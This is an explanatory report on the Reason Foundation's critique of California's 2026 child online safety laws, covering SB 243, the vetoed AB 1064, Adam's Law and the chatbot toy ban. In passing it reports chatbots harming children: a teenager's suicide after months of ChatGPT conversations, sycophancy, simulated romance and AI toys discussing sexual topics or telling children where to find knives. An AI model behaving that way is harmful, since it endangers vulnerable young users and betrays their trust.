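# The Reason Foundation's critique of California's 2026 child online safety laws

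## What had California already done to protect children online before 2026?

On September 10, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 bills meant to protect children online. The legal news service MLex reports in *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) that two of them bar teenagers from "addictive" social media products and limit their interactions with chatbots. In *California is reshaping online access in the name of child safety* (2026), a November 3 commentary for the libertarian think tank the Reason Foundation, Nicole Shekhovtsova objected that the state had begun to regulate the design of online services heavily before anyone had enough information to judge whether its earlier, lighter rules work.

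California's earlier rules date mostly from 2024 and 2025. Governor Newsom signed a law on social media feeds in September 2024, and on October 13, 2025 he signed three more, on warning labels, age signals and chatbots. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) announced those three as one package. People usually refer to the laws by bill number, which starts with AB if the bill began in the state Assembly and SB if it began in the Senate.

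The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that do not keep up a relationship with the user. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT may qualify, because the definition depends on what the system can do rather than how a company markets it. The definition's scope is still unsettled. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, warned that companies may remain unsure which of their products it covers. An operator is a person or company that makes a companion chatbot platform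 available to a user in California. Age assurance means any method of finding out or estimating a user's age, such as a signal sent by the device, a facial estimate or an identity document.

### Feeds, warning labels and age signals

SB 976, the 2024 law, restricts "addictive feeds", which select or rank other users' posts and videos using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 976* (2024), a platform may not provide such a feed to someone it actually knows is a minor without verifiable parental consent. From January 1, 2027, the platform needs that consent for every user it has not reasonably determined to be an adult. It is hard to see how a platform could determine this without some form of age assurance for everyone.

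Platforms also need parental consent to send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays from September through May. Parents get a set of controls, and a default setting limits a child to one hour of addictive feed a day. When Newsom signed the bill, he spoke of "endless hours wasted late into the night", according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs landmark bill to protect kids from social media addiction* (2024). SB 976 leaves the decision about addictive feeds to parents instead of banning the feeds, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta defended it on that ground, saying in a statement that it "puts families in control."

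Only the attorney general can enforce SB 976, and a technology trade group has challenged the law in court. Platforms must also disclose each year how many minors use them, how many of those minors have a parent's consent for an addictive feed, and how many have parental controls turned on. The attorney general's office has until January 1, 2027 to write the rules on age assurance and parental consent. It published a proposal on May 15, 2026 and was still reviewing public comments in late November, according to the California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). A separate state office then has 30 working days to review the final rules, so they could easily miss the deadline.

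AB 56 requires platforms to show a health warning but doesn't change the feed. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 56* (2025) prescribes the warning's text, in black letters on a white background. The warning cites the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesperson on public health. It states that social media may benefit some young people, but that researchers have linked it to serious mental health harms and it "has not been proven safe for young users." The first time a user opens the platform each day, the warning must fill at least a quarter of the screen for ten seconds, though the user can dismiss it sooner. After three hours of use that day, it must fill three quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, with no way to skip it, and it must reappear at least once an hour after that.

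The three-hour mark probably comes from the law's findings, which cite a study that found twice the risk of poor mental health outcomes among children and adolescents who used social media for at least three hours a day. A platform may omit the warning for users it has reasonably determined to be over 17, so adults whose age it has not determined will also see it. AB 56 takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives private individuals no right to sue.

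Both of these laws depend on a platform being able to tell a child from an adult, and AB 1043 is the state's attempt to supply that information at the level of the device. CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025) carries the text as the Legislature passed it. It works like this:

- A parent who sets up a phone or computer for a child enters the child's birth date or age.
- The operating system turns that into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
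- The developer of an app must request the bracket when the user downloads and launches the app.
- The developer must then treat the bracket as the main evidence of the user's age, unless it already holds clear and convincing information that the bracket is wrong.

The law treats a developer that has received the signal as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores it. Penalties run up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, and only the attorney general can seek them. The law does not require anyone to check the parent's answer against an identity document or a face scan. This spares families an intrusive check, but it also means that a child using a device set up with an adult's age will appear to be an adult to every app on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agrees that AB 1043 does not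 require age verification but still considers it unconstitutional.

AB 1043 takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a further six months for devices that people had already set up. Newsom signed it, but in a message printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), he noted complaints from streaming services and video game developers that the scheme did not suit accounts shared by a family, and he urged lawmakers to address them in 2026. Lawmakers passed an amending bill, AB 1856, which became law on September 10, 2026.

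### SB 243, the first chatbot law

SB 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Of the four laws it is the only one whose duties toward users had all begun by the time Newsom signed the 2026 package. Some of those duties apply whatever the user's age. An operator must:

- give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human;
- maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and publish the details on its website;
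- include in that protocol a crisis referral, that is, a message directing a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line;
- disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

An operator without such a protocol may not let its chatbot engage with users at all. For a user whom the operator *knows* to be a minor, it must also:

- disclose that the user is interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled;
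- by default, remind the user at least every three hours of a continuing interaction to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct, or from directly stating that the minor should engage in such conduct.

Starting July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A person who suffers an actual injury because of a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. SB 976, AB 56 and AB 1043 give families no comparable right to sue.

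These requirements are fairly modest. An operator complies even if a child dismisses the break reminder and keeps talking. The rule on sexual content covers images and direct encouragement, so on a plain reading it does not cover a written erotic role-play that contains neither. The protections specific to minors apply only when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, and SB 243 does not require operators to find out how old their users are. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the meaning of "knows" may depend on what information an operator collects and on how the law interacts with AB 1043. AB 1043's device signal could tell operators which users are children, but it does not start until 2027, so SB 243 has had to work without it for its whole first year.

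The Future of Privacy Forum noted that an earlier draft of the bill required audits by outside parties, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passage. Mithani (2025) reported in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* that two prominent child safety groups, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, withdrew their support after the Legislature weakened the bill and backed a rival bill instead.

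### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

The rival was AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 243 tells operators what procedures to have; AB 1064 would have decided whether a child could use the product in the first place. It prohibited operators from making a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an Assembly analysis of the bill, lists six:

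- encouraging the child toward self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating;
- offering mental health therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or safety, a tendency known as sycophancy;
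- optimizing for engagement at the expense of the other five safeguards.

Supporters pointed to lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, argued that such harms result from companies designing chatbots to simulate attachment and intimacy. An industry coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association replied that no general-purpose model could meet the bill's standard. The coalition wrote that weight-loss tips may help most users but would count as encouragement to a child with an eating disorder, even if the chatbot had no way of knowing about the disorder. It argued that companies could safely comply only by shutting out everyone under 18.

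The two sides largely agreed on the bill's scope. According to the Assembly analysis, the definition covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained relationships, including the version of ChatGPT in the Raine case. They disagreed about whether anyone could meet the "not foreseeably capable" standard. The industry had a point, because a language model can produce an enormous range of text, and a company can make a bad answer rare much more easily than it can show that the model is incapable of one. But the bill's supporters could reasonably argue that a company that cannot rule out its chatbot encouraging a child's suicide has not obviously earned the right to offer it to children.

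Newsom sided with the industry. He vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, hours after signing SB 243, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). In his veto message, also in the *Assembly Journal*, he called the behaviors that the bill targeted "abhorrent" but warned that its restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He wrote that adolescents need to learn how to interact safely with AI, and that the state cannot prepare them for a future full of AI by keeping them away from it.

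In the message, Newsom also described the reports required by SB 243 as a way to help policymakers understand how companion chatbots may affect mental health. He promised to work with the Legislature on a bill "next year" that would build on SB 243's framework. The reports do not begin until July 2027, so when SB 243 became law, the governor was already planning to legislate again before receiving them.

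Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Other child safety and civil society groups objected to the measure and argued for the ordinary legislative process, and the two sponsors paused the effort, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Lawmakers then built on the measure's framework in two parallel bills. Senator Steve Padilla, who had also written SB 243, wrote one of them, SB 1119, which became Adam's Law.

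### The Reason Foundation

The Reason Foundation is a nonprofit whose analysts write policy studies, commentaries, legislative testimony and court briefs on many subjects. Its technology team follows California legislation closely. In the *Roundup of California's 2026 technology bills* (2026), the team assesses each bill by whether it fosters innovation, competition and consumer choice. Child safety is not one of those criteria, though the team could presumably still discuss a bill's effect on children. Shekhovtsova, a technology policy analyst at the foundation, published the critique as a foundation commentary, not as an article in *Reason*, the foundation's libertarian magazine.

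## What does the Reason Foundation argue?

Shekhovtsova argues that the 2026 session took "a more prescriptive approach" than earlier ones, and cites SB 976, which left personalized feeds to parents, as an example of the older approach. The commentary mentions "a few positive examples to follow" from 2026, including protections for students and for adults who want to take down childhood videos that their parents posted and made money from. But Shekhovtsova objects to "the broader trend toward heavier regulations and design mandates". The trend matters outside California because, as Shekhovtsova points out, other states often pass bills that mirror California's.

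According to the Reason Foundation's staff profile *Nicole Shekhovtsova*, Shekhovtsova holds a Master of Laws degree and specializes in privacy, digital assets and AI regulation. In earlier commentaries, Shekhovtsova opposed SB 1047, a broad California AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Shekhovtsova calls the trend "concerning". The foundation's magazine, Reason, was blunter about the 2026 package, publishing *This California social media law is a privacy and free speech 'nightmare'* (2026) the day after the signing.

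### The premises and the conclusion

Written out step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In recent years California passed relatively light rules to protect children online, such as SB 976. (A claim about facts.)
2. In 2026 it passed more prescriptive laws that heavily regulate how companies design their services. (A claim about facts, though "heavily" is a judgment.)
3. When it did so, nobody had enough information to determine whether the lighter rules work. (A claim about facts.)
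4. A legislature should find out whether lighter rules work before it imposes heavier ones. (A claim about how to legislate.)
5. Other states often copy California, so a premature law there affects children and companies elsewhere. (A claim about facts.)
6. Therefore California acted too soon, and its turn toward heavier regulation is a bad example for other states. (The conclusion.)

Shekhovtsova's argument depends on the rule about how to legislate, which the opening paragraphs imply but don't state. Someone could agree that nobody yet knows whether SB 243 works and still want stronger protections immediately if the danger to children seemed serious enough.

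The 2026 laws are clearly more prescriptive than California's earlier ones. AB 1709 bars covered platforms from giving users under 16 a personalized feed, which SB 976 had left to parents to decide, and Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors with broader ones. But California already regulated design before 2026, through SB 976's default time limit on feeds and AB 56's timed health warnings. Shekhovtsova's wording, "more prescriptive," is consistent with this difference of degree.

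The evidence for California's influence is decent, at least on chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 1, 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws share several themes: telling users they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis, and stopping chatbots from misrepresenting themselves as licensed professionals. But they differ considerably in which products they cover and what they require.

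Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) reports that Washington's law defines the chatbots it covers in nearly the same terms as California's SB 243. This looks like borrowing, although New York also had a law in force that could have been the model. If these states were copying California, they were copying SB 243, the lighter law, since Newsom did not sign Adam's Law until nine days after Tobey and colleagues published their count.

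The foundation also describes a second way in which California's rules spread. Companies often find it easier to follow a very large market's rules everywhere than to build a separate product for that market, so California's requirements can reach users in states that never passed them. In its roundup of the 2026 bills, the foundation adds that Congress has left room for this by not setting comprehensive federal rules for many new technologies. This wider reach makes the 2026 laws matter more, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken, since the spread of Adam's Law would be good if the law protects children well.

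### From AB 1064 to SB 243

In 2025, when AB 1064 was still pending, the Reason Foundation argued that restrictions should wait for evidence. *California needs tech solutions, not just poorly defined AI regulations* discusses an early version of the bill, which would have banned chatbots that foster "ongoing emotional attachment" in children or manipulate their behavior in harmful ways, with a fine of $25,000 per violation. The foundation objected that the bill did not define "emotional attachment" or "manipulate", and that no language model of the time could reliably tell whether a child was pretending, exploring a story or forming a real bond.

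The Reason Foundation predicted that cautious companies would remove all emotionally charged language from their chatbots, so children could no longer discuss the Harry Potter books with them. That seems far-fetched, but its complaint about the bill's definitions was reasonable. The version that Newsom later vetoed listed specific behaviors instead.

As an alternative, the foundation suggested that scholars and technology companies run research pilots on how AI affects children emotionally, and use the results to develop "evidence-based safeguards". It modeled the idea on a $100 million partnership between California, Google and academic institutions, which funds AI journalism tools and media literacy programs and to which Google contributes $75 million. The foundation did not say what should protect children while the pilots are running, an awkward gap in a commentary that begins with the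 suicide of a 14-year-old who had become intensely attached to a chatbot.

The Reason Foundation was much more favorable to SB 243. *Examining California's new tech-related laws*, its review of the 2025 legislative session, calls the law "a workable path forward" and welcomes the Legislature's preference for "narrower, more defensible rules". This praise is partly relative, since the review compares SB 243 with the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would bar minors from using AI companions, and describes new chatbot laws as inevitable given public fears, "some justified, some exaggerated."

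"Workable" refers to whether companies can follow the law. The foundation had no outcome data on SB 243 when it endorsed the approach, and it did not ask for any. In November 2026, Shekhovtsova treated the lack of information as a reason against going further. One can defend this difference in treatment, since a notice and a crisis protocol impose little burden if they turn out to be useless, while a rule that removes features or restricts access imposes more. But then the argument depends largely on the size of the burden, and the missing data matter mainly because the foundation already considers the newer rules burdensome.

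### Washington's bill and the chatbot toys

In February 2026 the Reason Foundation submitted a public comment to both chambers of Washington State's legislature on two companion bills about chatbots. *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) supported the sponsor's goal but warned that vague wording "would make compliance a guessing game", citing the phrases "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". The foundation expected courts to argue over tone and intent, and companies to block harmless conversations to be safe.

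It asked for objective, testable requirements about concrete product features. The two it singled out as comparatively concrete were the duty to disclose that the chatbot is not human and the duty to have a protocol for suicidal users, both of which SB 243 also contains. It also proposed an affirmative defense, meaning that an operator could escape liability for most violations by proving that it had taken reasonable steps to:

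- disclose clearly that the service is AI;
- adopt a protocol to stop the service from claiming to be human;
- adopt a protocol that refers users to a crisis service when they bring up suicide.

Under the proposed wording, the defense would depend on whether the operator took reasonable steps to adopt a protocol, so an operator could probably rely on it even if its crisis referrals helped few people. Washington's governor signed the House bill less than four weeks after the comment.

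One of the foundation's criticisms of Washington's bills applies equally to SB 243. In its comment, the foundation objected that the bills imposed extra duties once an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, without explaining how the operator should find out. It thought this would push companies either to collect more personal information or to restrict everyone. California will have AB 1043's device signal in 2027, which might justify milder criticism of SB 243, but the foundation did not make this connection in its review of that law.

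A month later the foundation opposed SB 867, a California bill to ban toys that contain companion chatbots. *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argued that the bill treated a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as a toy with neither, and that manufacturers would have no reason to compete on safety because even the safest chatbot toy would be illegal. California's existing toy rules identify specific hazards and set standards, and the foundation wanted the state to do the same for AI toys.

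The foundation also objected to the bill's scope. The draft covered any product designed for play by children under 18, which the foundation thought could include tutoring tools and learning platforms with playful designs. Lawmakers later lowered the age, and the bill they passed unanimously on August 31 covers toys for children under 16, according to Kantra's *California moves to ban AI chatbot toys for kids under 16* (2026). SB 867 became law on September 10, 2026. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) lists January 1, 2031 as the ban's end date.

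The foundation's comment on SB 867 complements Shekhovtsova's argument with one about information. The foundation wrote that a four-year ban "would only limit the insights manufacturers can offer", and that lawmakers would be no closer to a good framework when it expired. On this view, a ban is premature and also prevents the state from learning what a better rule would look like. That is a fair point about evidence from California, but the foundation also predicted in the same comment that foreign manufacturers would keep making these toys. If so, lawmakers could learn a good deal from what happened to children elsewhere.

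### Age signals and parental choice

The Reason Foundation's *Examining California's Digital Age Assurance Act* calls AB 1043 a "meaningful first step" because the law relies on a parent's word instead of identity documents. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws requiring "commercially reasonable" age checks. The foundation expected that phrase to push app stores toward driver's licenses, passports and credit cards, and it pointed to data breaches in 2025 at Discord, a messaging platform, and Tea, a dating advice app. It also warned of "potential complications if later paired with more restrictive bills", which more or less describes the 2026 package.

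The Reason Foundation's main request was to make the age signal optional for parents. It repeated this request in March 2026 in *California's Digital Age Assurance Act should make age disclosure voluntary*, a comment on AB 1856, a bill to amend the act. The foundation reported that operating system makers had by then interpreted the law as requiring all users, including adults, to give a birth date. It proposed letting account holders withhold this information and barring operating systems and app stores from demanding or verifying it.

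Making the device signal optional is in tension with waiting to see whether the lighter rules work, because it would weaken one of those rules and another, SB 243, depends on it. The signal is the least intrusive way for operators to learn which users are minors. If many parents skipped it, SB 243's protections for minors would reach fewer children, and a poor result for the law would be harder to interpret. The privacy case for an optional signal may still be strong.

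The foundation's first objection to AB 1709 was to an early draft that would have barred everyone under 16 from social media. In April, the Reason Foundation's *California Assembly Bill 1709 would violate the First Amendment* (2026) argued that this would unconstitutionally burden protected speech and replace parents' judgment with the state's. The final law restricts addictive features instead, so the constitutional objection does not apply in the same form. The objection about parents still largely applies, because SB 976 had let them consent to a personalized feed.

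Outcome data could not settle either objection. If a careful study found in 2028 that SB 976 had done nothing for children's sleep or mental health, the foundation could accept that finding and still hold that parents should decide, or that the First Amendment forbids the stricter rule. The demand for evidence is therefore only one of its reasons for opposing stricter laws, and perhaps not the most important one.

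### What the foundation would prefer

The foundation's state-level alternatives are mostly modest. It proposes clear disclosures, crisis protocols, better parental controls, wider use of existing safety tools, and age assurance that protects privacy "where needed". It also wants the Legislature to develop safety standards for toys with manufacturers. Its federal proposals go further because they would limit what states can do.

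The Reason Foundation's briefing *The Senate’s GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* opposes both requiring every chatbot user to verify their age and barring minors from AI companions. It recommends a law that targets harmful conduct, protects companies that follow good safety practices in good faith, and sets one national standard that overrides inconsistent state rules. *The Senate’s CHATBOT ACT could undermine privacy and free speech* makes a similar case against another federal bill, which would require companies to build chatbot services for minors around family accounts with the strictest settings on by default. The foundation objects that such design mandates would replace "outcome-based safety standards" and "freeze product design at enactment".

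The November commentary is broadly consistent with this record, as the foundation has regularly favored narrow rules and parental choice over bans and detailed mandates. Its objection to design mandates is less clear. In Washington it asked for objective, testable rules about product features. A ban on autoplay or infinite scroll for users under 16 is such a rule, since an inspector can open an app and check for the feature. The foundation seems to dislike rules that remove a feature or override a parent, rather than rules that add a notice or a safeguard. The term "design mandate" doesn't capture that distinction well, because a compulsory disclosure is also part of a product's design.

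Outcome-based standards also require someone to measure outcomes, and Shekhovtsova complains that California lacks the information to judge its existing rules. A national ceiling would address the worry about other states copying California, since no state could go beyond the federal rule. But it could also make rules harder to judge. If every state had to stop at the same light requirements, researchers could no longer compare children in states with lighter and heavier laws, which is one of the more practical ways to find out whether the lighter ones are enough.

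## What does Adam's Law change for children who use chatbots?

SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, repeals the three duties that SB 243 imposed when an operator knew a user was a minor and replaces them with a much longer set. SB 243's duties toward users of all ages remain, including the protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which counts everyone under 18 as a child. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1.

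### Who gets the protections

Every operator must either determine each user's age or give all its users the protections meant for children. An operator that gives everyone those protections may loosen the parent-controlled settings only for users it actually knows are adults.

An operator that determines ages must start with AB 1043's device signal. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, that the signal should largely settle a user's age in apps but may not establish the age of someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser. If it doesn't, the operator must meet SB 976's standard by reasonably determining that the user is not a minor. The attorney general's proposed rules under that law accept facial age estimates, government identification and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. They don't accept a user's own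 statement of age, so users could give up more privacy in a browser than in an app.

Operators can also exclude children. Those that do must check ages and publicly describe how they do it, but almost nothing else in the law applies to them. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with customizable personas, had already announced a ban on users under 18 after several lawsuits, according to *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's June draft. Admitting children is much more practical under Adam's Law than it would have been under the vetoed AB 1064, but some companies may still decide it isn't worth the trouble.

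### Checks before and after release

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risk of four kinds of harm to them:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child";
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

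The assessment must summarize the results of any tests for each harm, describe the methods, and cite the public benchmarks and research the operator consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify not running other tests. The operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. The law sets no passing score, and no agency has to approve the release. The operator must also publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how the chatbot is designed to prevent these harms and how the company complies with the law.

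An operator's first outside audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before launch if its chatbot first becomes public after that date. The operator then needs another audit every two years, and before any substantial modification that its own assessment shows will increase the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including the companies behind many of the specialized companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

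The auditor must report whether the operator has followed policies that satisfy the law, and must describe any tests of whether the operator's safeguards work. The attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the full, confidential report "for cause". The public gets only a high-level summary. Audits will therefore record what companies did but provide little data on outcomes.

### Crises and default settings

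The crisis protocol must include a timely referral to a hotline or text line, as SB 243's already does. The new part applies when an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. It must then do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this would risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so;
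- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent service.

CalMatters reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But the enacted text lets an operator choose the direct connection instead, even if a parent's account is linked. The duty to notify a parent is firmer only after harm has occurred. If an operator knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves, it must tell a parent, if practicable. It must also preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years, which could help a family that later sues.

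Four default settings apply to every child's account, and only a parent can change them:

- The chatbot has no persistent memory, meaning that it does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A single continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use of the operator's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

If no parent account is linked, nobody can change these settings. The law does not specify how long a child must wait between sessions, and the daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a teenager can switch to another company's product after two hours. Operators must promote their parental controls, which must also let parents block access entirely for children under 16.

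The rule on memory has an exception for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store past conversations for them to resume, as long as it does not use the conversations to build lasting profiles. It may also turn on persistent memory by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures, as could happen if memory reinforced earlier conversations on risky topics. For children of any age, the operator may keep information it needs to keep them safe or apply their preferences.

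### Forbidden behavior

Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from doing any of 14 things with a child. The main ones are:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drinking, drug use, disordered eating or serious harm to others;
- engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material;
- expressing or simulating romantic interest;
- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion;
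- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or from raising health or safety concerns with a suitable adult;
- trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless it is a federally regulated medical device;
- using praise or flattery that is excessive for the context;
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going;
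- helping the child to evade parental controls or hide use.

Adam's Law goes well beyond SB 243's rule on sexual content, but its standard is easier to meet than AB 1064's "not foreseeably capable" test. If a chatbot tells a child once that it loves them, its operator has not automatically broken the law. A court would ask whether the operator had taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

Some of the entries will still be hard to apply. A chatbot that comforts a grieving 12-year-old may or may not be encouraging the child to rely on it, and a cautious company might make its chatbot rather cold to be safe. The law does allow chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances.

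### Advertising, penalties and lawsuits

Operators may not target ads to children using their activity across other companies' services or personal information from their chats, and they may not sell personal information gathered through the chatbot. They may show labeled ads based on a child's age, approximate location, device, and any interest in goods or services the child expresses during the session.

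The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue over violations of the rules on the crisis protocol, default settings, notices and safeguards, or forbidden behaviors. Families cannot sue over the risk assessments or audits, and they can sue over advertising only if the operator failed to take reasonable measures to keep unlawful ads out of a child's chats.

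This right is narrower in one respect than the one in SB 243, because it covers only actual damages, with no minimum of $1,000 per violation. A claim for emotional harm must involve serious emotional distress, and a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000.

### A 14-year-old under both laws

Suppose a 14-year-old without a linked parent account uses a general-purpose chatbot on a phone and has grown attached to it. One night, after more than three hours of conversation, the child writes about suicide.

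In 2026, under SB 243, a chatbot's operator doesn't have to find out how old a user is. If it doesn't know that a user is a child, the child gets the same protections as an adult: a crisis referral and, if a reasonable person would be misled, a notice that the chatbot is AI. If it does know, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break after three hours, though the child can ignore the suggestion. SB 243 doesn't stop the chatbot from telling the child it loves them, recalling last week's conversation or sending a morning message asking where the child has been.

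Children may have less protection in the first half of 2027. Adam's Law repeals SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect on January 1, but its own rules on default settings, crisis protocols and forbidden behaviors do not apply until July 1. On a plain reading, California will have no chatbot rules specific to minors for those six months, apart from the new duty to determine ages. SB 243's general crisis referral would still apply, and operators may well keep SB 243's reminders voluntarily.

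From July 2027, the phone's signal should place the child in the bracket for ages 13 to 15. The session ends after an hour, and the chatbot does not draw on last week's conversation or send a message in the morning. The operator must take reasonable measures against simulated romance. If the operator judges a suicide threat credible and imminent, it has no linked parent to notify, so it must offer a direct connection to a crisis line.

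These protections depend on the operator learning the child's correct age. If a parent set up the phone with an adult's birth date, the child will have roughly the same protection as under SB 243.

### How prescriptive is the law?

The criticism that Adam's Law is too prescriptive applies best to the default settings. The law sets the number of hours and turns off notifications and memory, which leaves the operator little to decide. Most of the other duties set only a goal. The operator chooses how to test for psychological harm, recognize an imminent threat, and stop the chatbot from flirting with a child, and how often to repeat the notice that the chatbot is AI.

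TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, made the best case against the time limits. In a statement printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it argued that fixed limits replace the operator's risk assessment, which the bill elsewhere relies on to match safeguards to each product's risks. It added that the same limits would apply to a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork.

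This is a real drawback, because a student who spends two hours on math homework with ChatGPT could lose access for the rest of the day. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that almost 90% of ChatGPT's teenage users use it each week to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done. OpenAI might be able to avoid cutting students off by offering a separate study tool that falls outside the definition of a companion chatbot.

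But a parent can relax every one of these settings, which makes them more like SB 976's default limit of one hour of addictive feed a day than AB 1709's ban on addictive features. The settings are fixed only for children without a linked parent account. Some of those children will have absent or uninterested parents and may need the limits most, though they also have no way to get more time for homework.

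The parts of the law that leave the means of compliance open draw the opposite complaint, that they are too vague. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition of business groups, objected that many of the bill's restrictions were "detailed and prescriptive" but also lacked clear standards. Both can be true of the same bill, but replacing "reasonable measures" with something more exact will usually require the legislature to prescribe more.

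### The moratorium on chatbot toys

SB 867 is more prescriptive than anything in Adam's Law. It bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot until January 1, 2031, and the enacted text on GovBuddy has no exception for toys with strong safeguards or for parents who consent. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Violations carry the same civil liability as violations of SB 243.

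The two laws make an odd combination. From July 2027 a company may offer a chatbot to a ten-year-old on a tablet, with all the protections of Adam's Law, but no company may sell the child a teddy bear that contains the same chatbot. The difference is defensible because many toys are for very young children, and a child may confide more readily in a stuffed animal. Senator Steve Padilla's office cited research in which AI toys discussed sexually explicit topics in depth and told children where to find matches or knives. Padilla, who wrote the toy bill, said that it "hits the pause button" so that the state can get the protections right.

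The enacted text contains a ban and an expiration date, but it does not assign anyone to work on those protections or require a study, working group or draft standards. This supports the Reason Foundation's complaint that the ban merely postpones the safety questions, although lawmakers could still take them up before 2031. According to a legislative analysis of SB 867, the advocacy group Children Now sponsored the bill, and the Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association opposed it.

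### Passage and the industry's response

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, 2026, and the Senate passed it 39 to 0 on May 19, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The Assembly passed an amended version 64 to 4 on August 31, according to *A Victory for Children* from Padilla's office. The Senate accepted the amendments the same day, again by 39 to 0.

The Chamber's coalition, which included the Computer & Communications Industry Association, did not oppose the bill outright. It wanted amendments. Its April letter praised the general approach of letting young people use AI with different levels of protection, and welcomed the use of AB 1043's age signal in place of a second system. The industry got much of what it asked for between the June draft and the final law, but not on the default settings:

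| Issue | June draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified release |
| Audits | Every year, under the attorney general's regulations | Every two years, under rules in the law itself |
| Flattery | Ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses | Ban on praise or flattery that is excessive for the context |
| Punitive damages | Available | Removed |
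| SB 243's rules for minors | Kept alongside the new ones | Repealed |
| Emotional harm to "a reasonable child" | Included | Unchanged |
| Time limits | One hour per session, two hours per day | Unchanged |
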